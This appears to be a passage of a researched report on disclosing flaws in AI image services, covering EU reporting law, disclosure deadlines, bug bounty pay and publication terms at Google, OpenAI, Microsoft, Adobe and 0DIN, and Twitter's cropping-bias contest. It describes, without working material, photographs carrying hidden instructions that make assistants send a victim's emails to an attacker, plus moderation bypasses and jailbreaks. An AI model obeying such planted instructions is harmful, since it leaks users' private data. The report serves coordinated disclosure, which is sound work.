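Reporting a flaw to a regulator makes sense when the flaw may also break a law that the regulator enforces. If a service exposes customers' face photographs and the provider ignores the report, a data-protection authority can investigate. Jones tried this with the US Federal Trade Commission. However, regulators are rarely quick and may be unable to tell the finder what they are doing. Reporting to them does not replace warning the people who can change the service.

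From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also report severe security incidents.

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers remote computing only if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design, and the product would lose a function without it. The Act would therefore probably cover both a door camera and the face recognition that the camera's maker runs on its own servers. A labelling service that customers only call over the internet is probably not a product under the Act, though EU rules for cloud companies may apply to it. An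 app that sends pictures to another company's model is a harder case, because the app is a product but its maker did not design the model. A flaw in the model may therefore fall outside the app maker's reporting duty.

Even for a covered product, a researcher's report would not normally trigger the 24-hour deadline, because the duty applies when a malicious person has used the flaw, and good-faith testing does not count. The Act also requires manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, but only from December 2027. For now, researchers cannot expect much help from the Act when an image service does not reply.

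### Do deadlines help when there is no patch?

CERT/CC defends publishing unrepaired flaws partly on practical grounds. In its experience, when no qualified body discloses flaws, frustrated finders often feel they must publish the flaws themselves to force the vendor to act. A predictable deadline gives them a more careful alternative.

Google Project Zero goes further and argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes no meaningful difference to what attackers can do. Attackers often find the same flaws independently, it says, so secrecy may protect users less than it seems. A typical Project Zero report describes only one step of an attack, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. In return for this small risk, all users benefit from vendors that work faster. One vendor's response time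 improved by 40% over seven years, and another began issuing security updates twice as often.

Critics reply that publication helps attackers more than users, because only attackers can act on it at once. Their case is stronger for hosted image services than for installed software. An altered picture that gets past a moderation service may be a complete attack that needs no further work. Project Zero itself says that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer those that need little extra work, such as design flaws. Some model flaws may also be impossible to fix fully, so the period between publication and a fix could last for years.

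When a 90-day deadline passes, the finder could name the service, describe the effect and explain how customers can protect themselves, while withholding the attack code and working attack images. A bank that learns its liveness check accepts some synthetic videos can ask for a second proof of identity, and a shop can make its AI agent wait for the buyer's confirmation. Neither needs the video or photograph that caused the failure. The provider still faces publicity if it does nothing, so it keeps most of its incentive to fix the flaw.

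This compromise works least well when a description of the flaw is enough to let anyone exploit it, as with some jailbreaks that consist of a simple change of wording. If customers also have no way to protect themselves, the finder has a good reason to extend the embargo or publish only that the provider has left a serious report unresolved. There is little reason to keep quiet about a weakness that researchers have already described many times. Attackers have had years to read about noise and rotation, so another delay mainly keeps customers from learning that their service is still vulnerable.

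## What bug bounty programmes pay for and how the amount is set

Some providers pay for the reports they accept. The largest advertised awards are for flaws that expose people's accounts or data, and a flaw in an image model seldom qualifies unless it does the same. In November 2026, OpenAI advertised up to about $172,000 for an exceptional security flaw. A few months earlier, 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that buys reports of flaws in other companies' models, offered $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks.

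### The programmes compared

Google opened a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a single set of rules and reward tables for security and abuse issues. According to Arghire at SecurityWeek, Google sorts its products into three tiers. The flagship tier contains the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace programs. The standard tier contains AI Studio, Jules and the less central Workspace programs, and most other AI features belong to the lowest tier. An image tool inside a Gemini app would presumably count as flagship. Cloud Vision probably falls under the separate Google Cloud programme, which in March 2025 covered cloud products that Google said handle "reasonably sensitive user data".

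Adobe added a bonus tier for AI findings and listed its Firefly image-generation models among the products it covers. 0DIN accepts reports on many companies' models, and its *Program Scope* included the image generator DALL·E 3 in June 2026.

| Programme | Image products covered | Model flaws accepted | Model flaws excluded | Advertised pay | Who can take part | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
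| Google AI | Image features in Gemini, Search and other products | Changes to a victim's account, leaks of sensitive data, theft of model parameters | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, prompt injections without such effects | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Open | October 2025 |
| OpenAI security | Image features in ChatGPT and the API | Access to data or functions without permission | Safety problems that are not security flaws | Up to $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Open | November 2026 |
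| OpenAI safety | Agents that read pictures | Hijacked agents, leaked company information | Jailbreaks, content bypasses without demonstrable harm | Up to $7,500 at launch | Open | March 2026 |
| Adobe AI tier | Firefly image models, Photoshop AI Assistant, Lightroom AI Edits and others | Kinds range from prompt injection to model abuse | A separate AI exclusion list | Up to $15,000 | Open | Undated announcement |
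| 0DIN | DALL·E 3 and several vision-language models | Jailbreaks, content manipulation, extraction of model weights | Flaws in older model generations, some topics for some models | $500 to $15,000 | Open, except to the affected company's staff | Prices June 2026, terms October 2026 |

Amounts for Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta are best taken from those companies' current pages. Anthropic's bounty covers safeguards, so it may pay for some jailbreaks. Microsoft normally pays nothing for harmful content, and Amazon Web Services does not pay through its disclosure programme. 0DIN also buys flaws in products from all four companies, including Copilot, Amazon's Nova and Meta's Muse Spark.

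Programmes pay their maximum amounts for very different findings. OpenAI reserves its top award for exceptional security flaws, and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives reading other users' ChatGPT messages as an example. Google pays its $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. 0DIN pays its $15,000 for a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. Google pays up to $5,000 for flaws that allow its own models to be stolen, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

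Adobe offers $15,000 for "top-tier critical vulnerabilities" in the listed AI products. In its announcement, Adobe does not promise any payment to someone who merely gets Firefly to draw a forbidden picture. A finder would have to check the programme's exclusion list for that case before testing.

Press accounts seem to disagree about whether Google's programme covers prompt injection. Arghire writes that it is out of scope, but Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026) lists it among the flaws that can earn up to $30,000. The likeliest explanation is that Google pays for the harm an injection causes, such as a leak of a victim's files, and not for the injection itself.

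### How Google calculates an award

To set the amount, most programmes start with the severity of the flaw and the importance of the product. Google's general bounty rules, in a copy from February 2025, give a base amount for each combination of flaw and product tier. A flaw that lets an attacker run commands on one of Google's most important servers has a base of $101,010, while the same kind of flaw on the site of a minor acquisition may bring $1,337.

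The reward panel can then step the amount down, for instance because the impact is small, the victim has to do a lot, or the attack is unlikely to work in practice. Each reason moves the award to a fixed lower amount, such as from $5,000 to $3,133.70. Finally, the panel multiplies the result by a factor for report quality:

award = (base amount after any downgrades) × quality factor

The factor for report quality is 0.5 for a poor report, 1 for a good one and 1.5 for an exceptional one. A good report describes the flaw accurately, shows how to reproduce it and explains its impact. An exceptional report also analyses the root cause and proposes an effective fix. The panel makes the final decision and may add $1,000.

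Two of Google's examples show that a flaw's severity affects the reward far more than the quality of the report does. An exceptional report of a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server behind Google's login page would earn $151,515, while an equally good report of a less severe flaw on an acquired company's site, exploitable only after a million requests, would earn $300.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google's AI programme has a top base award of $20,000 and uses the same multipliers as Google's other programmes. A multiplier of 1.5 gives the advertised maximum of $30,000. Google's launch announcement, by Kotsovinos and Flynn, gives no amounts, so the base figures come from press reports, but these agree with each other and with the multiplier in Google's general rules. Android Authority still gave the maximum as $30,000 in May 2026.

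Suppose a hidden instruction in a photograph makes a Gemini app change something in the victim's account. If the panel awarded the maximum base amount and applied no downgrade, the finder would get one of the amounts in the first row:

| Effect and product tier | Poor report (× 0.5) | Good report (× 1) | Exceptional report (× 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed account or data, flagship | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
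| Changed account or data, standard | $7,500 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| Leaked sensitive data, flagship or standard | $7,500 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| Leaked sensitive data, other products | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |

The actual award could easily be lower. The panel may apply the downgrade for user interaction if the victim has to save the photograph from a website, upload it to Gemini and approve a request. The general rules reduce a $10,000 award to $7,500 but don't list a reduced amount for a $20,000 award, so a finder cannot calculate the exact amount in advance.

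The top multiplier is also harder to reach for an image model than for ordinary software. An outsider who sees only the model's answers can propose a sensible mitigation, such as asking the victim to confirm any change to the account, but can rarely establish why the photograph caused the behaviour. Unless the panel is lenient about the root cause analysis, $20,000 is a more realistic ceiling for such a report than $30,000.

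### OpenAI's bonuses

In November 2026, OpenAI increased its bug bounties mainly by raising awards below the maximum and adding new bonuses. It had raised the maximum base award from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*, and left it unchanged in 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base award of $30,000.

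The bonuses reward new features, good reports and loyalty to the programme. Punto Informatico gives multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The published total of $171,925 implies another 1.15 for a researcher in the top loyalty tier:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

OpenAI's second example uses the same multipliers. The reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. The higher amount is the $30,000 base multiplied by about 1.72. Clubic stresses that both amounts are illustrations, not payments OpenAI has made.

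A newcomer, who gets no loyalty bonus, would earn only $34,500 for an excellent report of the same account takeover if the flaw were in an older feature. Actual awards have also been far below the advertised maximum. Before the increase, OpenAI paid Parameter Labs only $5,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read private chats, as Punto Informatico notes.

The increase applies to security flaws. The separate safety programme offered up to $7,500 when it launched in March 2026, according to Quinn. If a flaw could fall under either programme, the triage teams' choice between them could change the possible award more than any bonus. Someone who finds that an image can make an agent expose another user's data should therefore explain clearly which permission the attack bypasses.

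### Novelty and duplicate reports

Providers normally pay only for flaws they do not already know about. Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw, so someone who independently finds the same one a day later gets nothing. Duplicate reports have become more common as researchers use AI to look for bugs. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that it now receives 15 times as many as in 2023.

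0DIN is more generous to the second finder. Under its terms of October 2026, people who report the same flaw within seven days of the first submission share the award if the flaw is of medium or higher severity. Two equally good reports of a $2,500 flaw would earn $1,250 each. If one report is better, its finder gets extra. For a low-severity flaw worth $500, the first three finders would get $500, $250 and $100, provided nobody had already told the vendor or the public.

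0DIN wants flaws that nobody has reported, and Google usually refuses to reward a flaw reported through a broker, so a finder who tries one may lose the chance of payment from the other. The finder can first send 0DIN a short summary and the name of the model, and 0DIN will say within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and what it might pay.

Rewards also fall when a kind of flaw becomes easy to find. In 2026, Google cut some rewards for its Chrome browser and removed bonuses for flaws that AI had made "almost routine" to find, according to Android Authority. In October, its open-source bounty stopped accepting reports of product flaws because automated reports were increasing and most were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). A report that traces an image flaw to one of Google's open-source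 libraries may therefore no longer qualify for that bounty, though Google's cloud programme still accepts some of these reports if the flaw affects a cloud product.

### Three image findings under two sets of rules

Suppose a researcher has made three findings. A photo album labels a picture of skiers as a dog. An altered picture gets past the moderation service that a website relies on. And a photograph contains a hidden instruction that makes an assistant send the victim's private emails to the attacker. Google's AI programme and OpenAI's safety programme would probably treat them as follows:

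| Finding | Google AI programme | OpenAI safety programme |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled photo | No award | No award |
| Moderation bypass | Probably no award | Unlikely, but possible case by case |
| Hidden instruction that leaks data | Up to $15,000 in a flagship product | Up to $7,500 at launch, if it works at least half the time |

The mislabelled photo harms nobody and would have failed Google's 2023 criteria. The categories Arghire lists for the current programme do not include wrong labels. The photo also fails OpenAI's test for unlisted flaws, which requires direct harm to users and a discrete fix.

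The moderation bypass is less clear-cut, because Google's 2023 criteria covered some misclassifications in security controls. But the current categories concern effects such as leaked data, stolen model parameters and lasting interference with a victim's AI tools. A bypass that only gets an altered picture published has none of these effects. If the website uses Google Cloud, the cloud programme's rules may apply instead.

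Whether OpenAI pays for a report depends partly on the fix the finder proposes. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A suggestion to train a better moderation model is such a request. If the bypass works because the service doesn't check one kind of upload, the finder can propose a specific fix, which makes payment more plausible, though OpenAI would still want evidence of real harm.

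The hidden instruction is the most likely to earn a bounty because both companies list its effect as something they reward. The victim is clearly someone other than the attacker, and there is no dispute that private emails should stay private. The finder can count how often the attack succeeds, and the provider can fix at least part of the problem without retraining the model, for instance by making the assistant ask before it sends anything. The same text in an email or a web page could earn the same award, because none of these reasons depends on the instruction being in a picture.

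The finder still has to demonstrate the attack safely. Google allows tests only on the finder's own accounts, and ITPro reports that victim accounts in tests for OpenAI's safety programme must also belong to the finder. Google's panel considers a flaw's maximum impact, so the finder does not have to read a stranger's messages to show how serious it is.

0DIN ranks the three findings differently. Under its terms, a leak of data through an application has low to medium severity, so it would normally earn at most $2,500. This is much less than Google's maximum, so a finder would usually do better to report the leak to the provider. But for a jailbreak of an image generator, 0DIN's $500 to $1,000 may be the only standing offer. The finder may need to ask first whether DALL·E 3 still qualifies, since 0DIN's terms require a flaw to affect the latest available generation of a model, and DALL·E 3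 dates from 2023.

### Few public awards for image-model flaws

Companies have paid for reports of many AI flaws, but there are few public records of awards for flaws in image models. Adobe and 0DIN advertise prices for such flaws, but this does not show that anyone has been paid. Providers also tend to publish totals that combine all kinds of AI product.

TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that Google had paid $890,000 for AI-related flaws by the end of 2025. That total does not separate flaws in image services from flaws in text services, or attacks that mislead a model from conventional bugs in the software around it. Google's programme as a whole paid $17.1 million in 2025 alone, so AI was a small part of its spending.

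Google plans to publish reports that it receives on or after 1 December 2026 and rewards with $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and let researchers remain anonymous. The announcement refers to the Google and Alphabet programme, and it is unclear whether the separate AI programme is included. Even if it is, most reports of image flaws would probably earn less than $10,000 and so would not be published.

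The clearest public example is a 2021 competition in which Twitter paid fixed prizes for finding bias in the model that cropped its users' photographs. It was not a permanent bounty, and it covered social harms rather than security holes.

### Twitter's cropping competition

Twitter cropped photographs for previews around the point that a saliency model estimated a person would look at first. In the autumn of 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the system favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. Other users then ran their own tests with people of different races, genders and ages, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021).

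Twitter's own analysis confirmed that its image-cropping model did not treat everyone fairly. In May 2021, the company began showing standard photographs uncropped on phones. It then held a competition for outsiders to find further biases and other possible harms in the model. Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team led the competition, which began on 30 July 2021, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Twitter announced the winners about ten days later.

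Entries to Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty challenge were difficult to judge because they could concern completely different harms. In *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi explain that the team adapted ideas from privacy and security risk assessment. The judges gave different numbers of points to different kinds of harm and paid particular attention to representational harms, in which a system demeans or overlooks a group of people. They also graded each entrant's code and written explanation of why the approach mattered.

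Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500, The Next Web (2021) reported. He took a counterfactual approach, changing features of a face to see how the model's preference changed. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* describes his tool as optimising faces so that the model was less likely to crop them out. The model favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine.

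The other winners shared the remaining $3,500 of the $7,000 prize money. The second-placed entry found that the model rarely chose people with white hair as the most important person in a group, and examined photographs that included people with disabilities. The third-placed entry found a preference for English over Arabic writing in memes. Twitter gave the innovation prize to an entry that found a preference for lighter-skinned emojis. The prize for the most generalisable entry went to an adversarial method that avoided the crop by padding the picture.

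Twitter concluded that the biases were probably part of the model and often came from its training data, which recorded where people looked in pictures. It planned to use the scoring system in its own risk assessments and to continue moving away from this kind of cropping. The findings could help other companies that used similar public data. AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment's unusual openness but thought it fell far short of addressing the harms of algorithmic bias.

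The competition had two advantages that most bounties for hosted services lack. Entrants could run the cropping model themselves, so they could test many pictures and look for patterns without putting a live service at risk. The prizes were also fixed, so Twitter would pay no more than $7,000 however many problems people found. When several entries identified similar harms, it could compare their quality instead of deciding who had reported a bias first.

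It was also easy for Twitter to expose this product to criticism, because the company had already begun to phase it out. The competition shows that a company can score and reward model flaws that have no conventional security impact, but it is weaker evidence that a company would do so for a product it still depends on.

### Private campaigns for jailbreaks

Providers that exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties sometimes pay selected researchers to look for them. OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, such as dangerous biological content in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers can apply when one opens. In 2024, Google said it planned to give grants to specific researchers for work on jailbreaks and other topics outside its bounty programme.

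In a private campaign, the provider can define one forbidden result, such as a usable answer to a list of dangerous questions, and reject everything else. This makes reports easier to compare than in a public programme where thousands of people send small variations of the same prompt. The provider also knows which accounts belong to testers, so it can let them continue without giving everyone the same freedom. Limiting the number of participants and the length of the campaign keeps the cost under control, even if testers could keep finding jailbreaks indefinitely.

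Google presents its grants partly as a way to learn how to classify the impact of jailbreaks and recognise duplicates. Difficulties with these tasks were two of its reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the public programme. Grants can also pay for work that finds no qualifying bug, which ordinary bounties do not.

Selected researchers can apparently earn considerably more than the average reporter at Google's invitation-only hacking events, which also cover security flaws. In its first year of rewards for generative AI, Google received over 150 reports and paid over $55,000, or roughly $370 per report. At a separate event on language-model products, it paid more than $87,000 for 35 reports, or about $2,500 per report, according to Google (2025). Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* states that researchers at an AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 filed over 70 reports and earned over $400,000,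 or about $5,700 per report.

These averages are not a fair comparison, because the public total probably includes many invalid reports, while Google chooses experienced people for its events and may direct them to promising targets. Still, the event totals are a poor guide to what a researcher without an invitation is likely to earn.

Outsiders learn little about a private campaign except that it took place and perhaps how much the provider paid. They usually cannot see how many attempts failed, which safeguards broke or whether the provider repaired them. If a campaign produces no jailbreak, the model might be robust, the task might have been too narrow or the participants might have had too little time. Google's new publication policy may not help, because it exempts reports from special events and grants that may involve unreleased products.

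It is hard to tell whether such campaigns exist for image generators. Neither of OpenAI's examples concerns pictures, and Google does not say whether its planned grants would cover them. Someone who finds a way to make a generator produce fake nude pictures of real people may therefore have no public bounty to claim and no way to know whether invited testers have already reported it. They can still use the content-reporting form, but they would not be paid for the report.

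## What accepting a bounty means for publication, and what bounties achieve

A researcher who wants a bounty must accept the programme's terms, which usually restrict what they may publish and when. Submitting a vulnerability to Microsoft means accepting its terms, even if Microsoft never pays. The restrictions range from a request for reasonable notice at Google to a period of secrecy with no fixed end at 0DIN.

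### Publication terms at four programmes

As of December 2025, Google asked researchers for reasonable advance notice of publication but did not require them to get its consent. A researcher who published before Google had time to fix the flaw would usually lose the reward, though the panel decided case by case. The same policy covers generative AI. Google summarizes the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence", and its staff comment on drafts that researchers choose to send them.

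OpenAI is stricter: its November 2025 rules required researchers to keep the details confidential until its security team authorised their release. The team aimed to do this within 90 days of the report, but the rules gave researchers no right to publish if it took longer. The programme also follows Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, under which nobody may publish a submission without the programme owner's consent. Bugcrowd applies its disclosure policies to duplicates and out-of-scope reports too, so researchers can be bound to confidentiality even when they receive no bounty.

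Microsoft prohibits disclosure to third parties until it has fixed the flaw, and the ban expressly covers paper reviews and conference submissions. After the fix, the researcher may publish a high-level description but must withhold exploit code and other details useful to attackers for another 30 days. A researcher who sets Microsoft a deadline for the fix, such as Project Zero's 90 days, forfeits the bounty.

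0DIN requires confidentiality while it validates a report, which normally takes two weeks. If the researcher then signs a contract, the confidentiality lasts until 0DIN publishes the flaw. For a flaw in an application, 0DIN gives the vendor up to 120 days before publishing, provided it has reached the vendor. For a flaw in a model, 0DIN publishes once it decides, in its "sole discretion", that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. There is no deadline for that decision.

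| Programme and date of terms | When the researcher may publish | Who may use the submission | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2025 | After reasonable notice, without consent | No licence in the programme rules | Usually the reward |
| OpenAI, November 2025, with Bugcrowd's terms | When OpenAI consents | Bugcrowd, its customers and sponsors | Current and future rewards on Bugcrowd |
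| Microsoft, 2026 | In outline after the fix, in detail 30 days later | Microsoft, including for marketing | Repayment of the bounty and exclusion |
| 0DIN, October 2026 | When 0DIN publishes | Mozilla | No penalty in the general terms |

Programmes also differ in the rights they take over submissions. Microsoft lets researchers keep ownership but takes a permanent licence to use and commercialise a submission, without guaranteeing payment or credit. Bugcrowd's standard terms require researchers to have their employer's approval and to assign Bugcrowd their testing results, meaning the information about vulnerabilities they found on the tested systems. A university that claims rights in its staff's research may object, so an academic should ask before submitting anything.

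Academics may not receive the money either. When public-sector employees, including those in education, earn a bounty, Microsoft pays it to their organisation and requires a signed gift letter. A lecturer could therefore accept the limits on publication in return for a payment to the university.

### What the terms mean for a paper deadline

The research group in the earlier example reports a flaw on 1 March 2026, submits its paper to ACM CCS on 29 April and plans a preprint for 1 June. Suppose the provider fixes the flaw on 20 June.

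Under Google's rules, the group could probably submit the paper on time, because the notice rule concerns public disclosure and reviewers keep the paper confidential. But the preprint would appear 19 days before the fix, so the group could lose its reward. Waiting until 20 June to post the preprint would remove that risk.

The group would need OpenAI's permission before submitting the paper on 29 April, since reviewers are outsiders too. The 90-day target for authorisation is a month later, on 30 May, so the group should ask for permission for confidential review when it sends the report. If OpenAI then authorised publication by 30 May, the preprint could appear as planned.

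Submitting the paper on 29 April would break Microsoft's terms. The group would have to wait for the fix and submit to a later conference, and could publish the attack details from 20 July. Microsoft also wants researchers to contact it before they give a talk or publish a paper about a fixed flaw.

If the group signed a contract with 0DIN on 15 March and 0DIN reached the vendor that day, the vendor's 120 days for an application flaw would end on 13 July, long after the paper deadline. For a model flaw, the group could not plan for any conference, because 0DIN alone decides when to publish.

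Researchers who care more about publishing than about the money can often avoid these restrictions. Microsoft lets people opt out of its bounty programme by email, though it keeps the licence to anything they have already submitted. Bugcrowd advises researchers to report out-of-scope flaws directly to the company if they want to keep the right to publish them. OpenAI accepts research papers on model safety at a separate email address and may reward a few of them. It does not accept reports of jailbreaks through its security programme on Bugcrowd, so researchers can report them through its model-feedback form without using Bugcrowd.

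Researchers cannot always report a flaw outside a bounty programme, and when they can, there may be conditions. Anthropic has closed its separate disclosure programme and now directs all reports to its bounty programme. OpenAI requires anyone who reports a security incident to it directly to share the information "unconditionally". Under its bounty rules, OpenAI withdraws safe harbour from people who use threats to get a response. Telling a provider when a paper will appear is different from threatening to publish unless it pays, but the researcher's message should make this clear.

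Private campaigns are the worst choice for someone who needs a publication. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sign a non-disclosure agreement, but may say that the programme exists and that they take part. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which pays for jailbreaks on dangerous biological topics, the agreement covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. OpenAI (2026) made this campaign a permanent private programme in July and kept the agreement. A PhD student who joins either programme may be unable to use the work in a thesis.

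### Do bounties buy silence?

This complaint is older than bounties for AI. In 2019, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh found a flaw in the video-calling software Zoom. He declined the company's offer of a bounty because of the non-disclosure terms. According to ProPrivacy, Zoom agreed to remove the component that made the attack possible only after he published the flaw and the public reacted angrily.

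In April 2020, Schneier on Security's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* drew attention to an investigation by the security magazine CSO, which found that platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd were selling companies researchers' silence. Katie Moussouris, HackerOne's former chief policy officer, was among those who called this a "perversion" of bug reporting. Schneier on Security also quotes Leitschuh's complaint in the investigation that the platforms did not hold companies to a 90-day deadline.

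In *Everything Old Is New Again*, a 2025 talk on the legal restrictions that bounty platforms impose, the lawyer Kendra Albert described coordinated disclosure as a compromise between companies and supporters of full disclosure. Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) argues that the compromise works only while researchers can still threaten to publish everything. If a contract removes that threat, the company has less reason to hurry. One reader of that post added that researchers under such contracts cannot compare notes, so they cannot check whether a platform was right to call a report a duplicate.

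This criticism applies to the AI programmes to different degrees. It applies least to Google, which requires only notice. Microsoft requires silence until the flaw is fixed, which is reasonable for an ordinary bug but could mean years for a model flaw that nobody knows how to repair. OpenAI's requirement of consent is closest to what Leitschuh objected to. Yet OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other companies' products, allows it in certain circumstances to tell the public without the vendor's consent.

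Providers have customers to protect while they work on a fix. They can also argue that the restriction is voluntary, because a researcher who refuses the money can report elsewhere or publish. That argument is less convincing when a provider accepts reports only through its bounty programme, or makes its safe harbour depend on the same rules.

### Does payment steer research?

A second criticism is that bounties draw researchers toward work that pays. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the open-source data transfer tool curl, ran a bounty for years and valued this effect. Full-time bounty hunters "focus on projects that pay", he told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, so a payment let curl compete for their time. But this leaves them less time for unpaid work. If a provider pays for leaked emails and not for moderation bypasses, someone who lives on bounties has little reason to study moderation.

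*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay, criticises OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for covering too few kinds of harm. Its author found that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six flaws, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but adds that outsiders can't tell because OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it accepts or rejects. The essay also objects to OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time, since an attacker may need only one success.

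*If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it?* (2018) argues that private bounties are really penetration tests, in which a company hires people to attack its systems. A private programme gives strangers who happen to find a flaw no incentive to report it, because they don't know the programme exists. This fits the current jailbreak campaigns quite well. OpenAI and Anthropic announce theirs publicly, but someone who finds a jailbreak without having been accepted into the campaign still gets nothing.

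### What the providers' figures can show

Providers reply that bounties bring them reports they would otherwise not get. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) gives the usual reasons for offering bounties. They help a company find bugs it may have missed, and they give hackers an incentive to report bugs instead of using them in attacks.

Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 researchers in a year and said they had helped it identify and resolve more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities (Microsoft, 2025). It paid over $20 million the following year, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

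These figures show that people send useful reports to programmes that pay, but not how many of those reports would have arrived without payment, because none of the figures includes a comparison with an unpaid programme. They also combine ordinary software bugs with flaws in AI models. Google's mitigation rate of about one in six for early reports on generative AI is more relevant, but it also lacks an unpaid comparison group.

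The evidence for the criticisms also has gaps. The Zoom case, the CSO investigation and the essay on private bounties all predate bounties for generative AI. They document what some researchers experienced, but not how often a bounty delayed publication or left users exposed for longer. A study could measure this by comparing the time from report to publication for flaws of similar severity that did and did not earn a bounty. There are too few public records of awards for image services to do such a study on them.

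Bounties seem to work for the flaws they cover. They rarely cover adversarial examples, so neither the benefit nor the restriction on publishing is likely to apply to those.

### One attack, several providers

An altered photograph that misleads one company's model may mislead several others. Suppose one hidden instruction makes assistants from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI leak a user's emails. The researcher who finds it can report it to all three, and each company decides separately whether to pay and whether the researcher was the first to report it to them. The companies share no register of who found an attack first. If someone else reported it to Microsoft a week earlier, the researcher could lose that award and still receive the other two.

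The programmes also define "first" differently. Google pays only for a flaw it did not know about. Microsoft still pays the first outside reporter if its own staff know about the flaw but have not released a fix, and may pay a later reporter for new information. Bugcrowd requires that the report be the first and lead to a change in code or configuration. Requiring a change could exclude a real model flaw if the provider decides to leave the fix to its next model.

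It is less clear whether a payment from one provider can restrict what the researcher tells another. Microsoft bans disclosure of the submission, and a report to Google would describe a test of Google's product. But both reports would explain the same photograph, so on a strict reading the researcher would disclose part of the Microsoft submission to a third party. Google's rules are easier to reconcile with a warning to other companies, because Google objects to private disclosure for purposes "other than actually fixing the bug".

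A flaw shared by several providers also complicates publication. If Google has fixed it and Microsoft has not, a paper that names only Google still shows readers how to attack Microsoft's service. A researcher who promised the slowest provider confidentiality may therefore have to delay publishing about all of them, including companies that paid nothing. 0DIN's terms come close to making this explicit for model flaws, since 0DIN delays disclosure until the attack no longer matters for mainstream models in general.

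The researcher can reduce these problems by sending each company a separate report on the same day, based only on tests of that company's product. In each report, the researcher should ask for written permission to coordinate with the other recipients. If a provider refuses, warning the others probably matters more than collecting its bounty.

### Weak reports and the restrictions of 2026

Payment also attracts reports that nobody has checked. Stenberg told Computer Weekly that more than 15% of the reports curl received in earlier years described real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did from 2025. The number of reports doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the team had more to check, but at these rates it apparently found fewer real flaws.

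Early in 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability. Stenberg ended the bounty in January and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. He does not blame AI alone, and thinks researchers may already have found the easier bugs. But he says that weak reports used to be easy to recognise, and that many are now long, detailed and plausible. When he asks a question, some reporters paste it into a chatbot and send him the answer.

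Other organisations imposed restrictions later in the year. GitHub received a flood of AI-generated reports and now has a public and a private bounty programme, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Apple capped the number of open reports because unvalidated AI findings had filled its review queue, according to Ticong (2026) in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. In October, Help Net Security reported that Google had frozen part of its open-source bounty for similar reasons.

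| Programme | Change in 2026 | Confirmation | Likely effect on reports about image services |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | Bounty ended in January | Its founder, to Computer Weekly | None |
| GitHub | Split into public and private programmes by July | Press report by Hale | Little, as GitHub mainly hosts code |
| Apple | Open reports capped by August | Press report by Ticong | Possible for image features in Apple's products |
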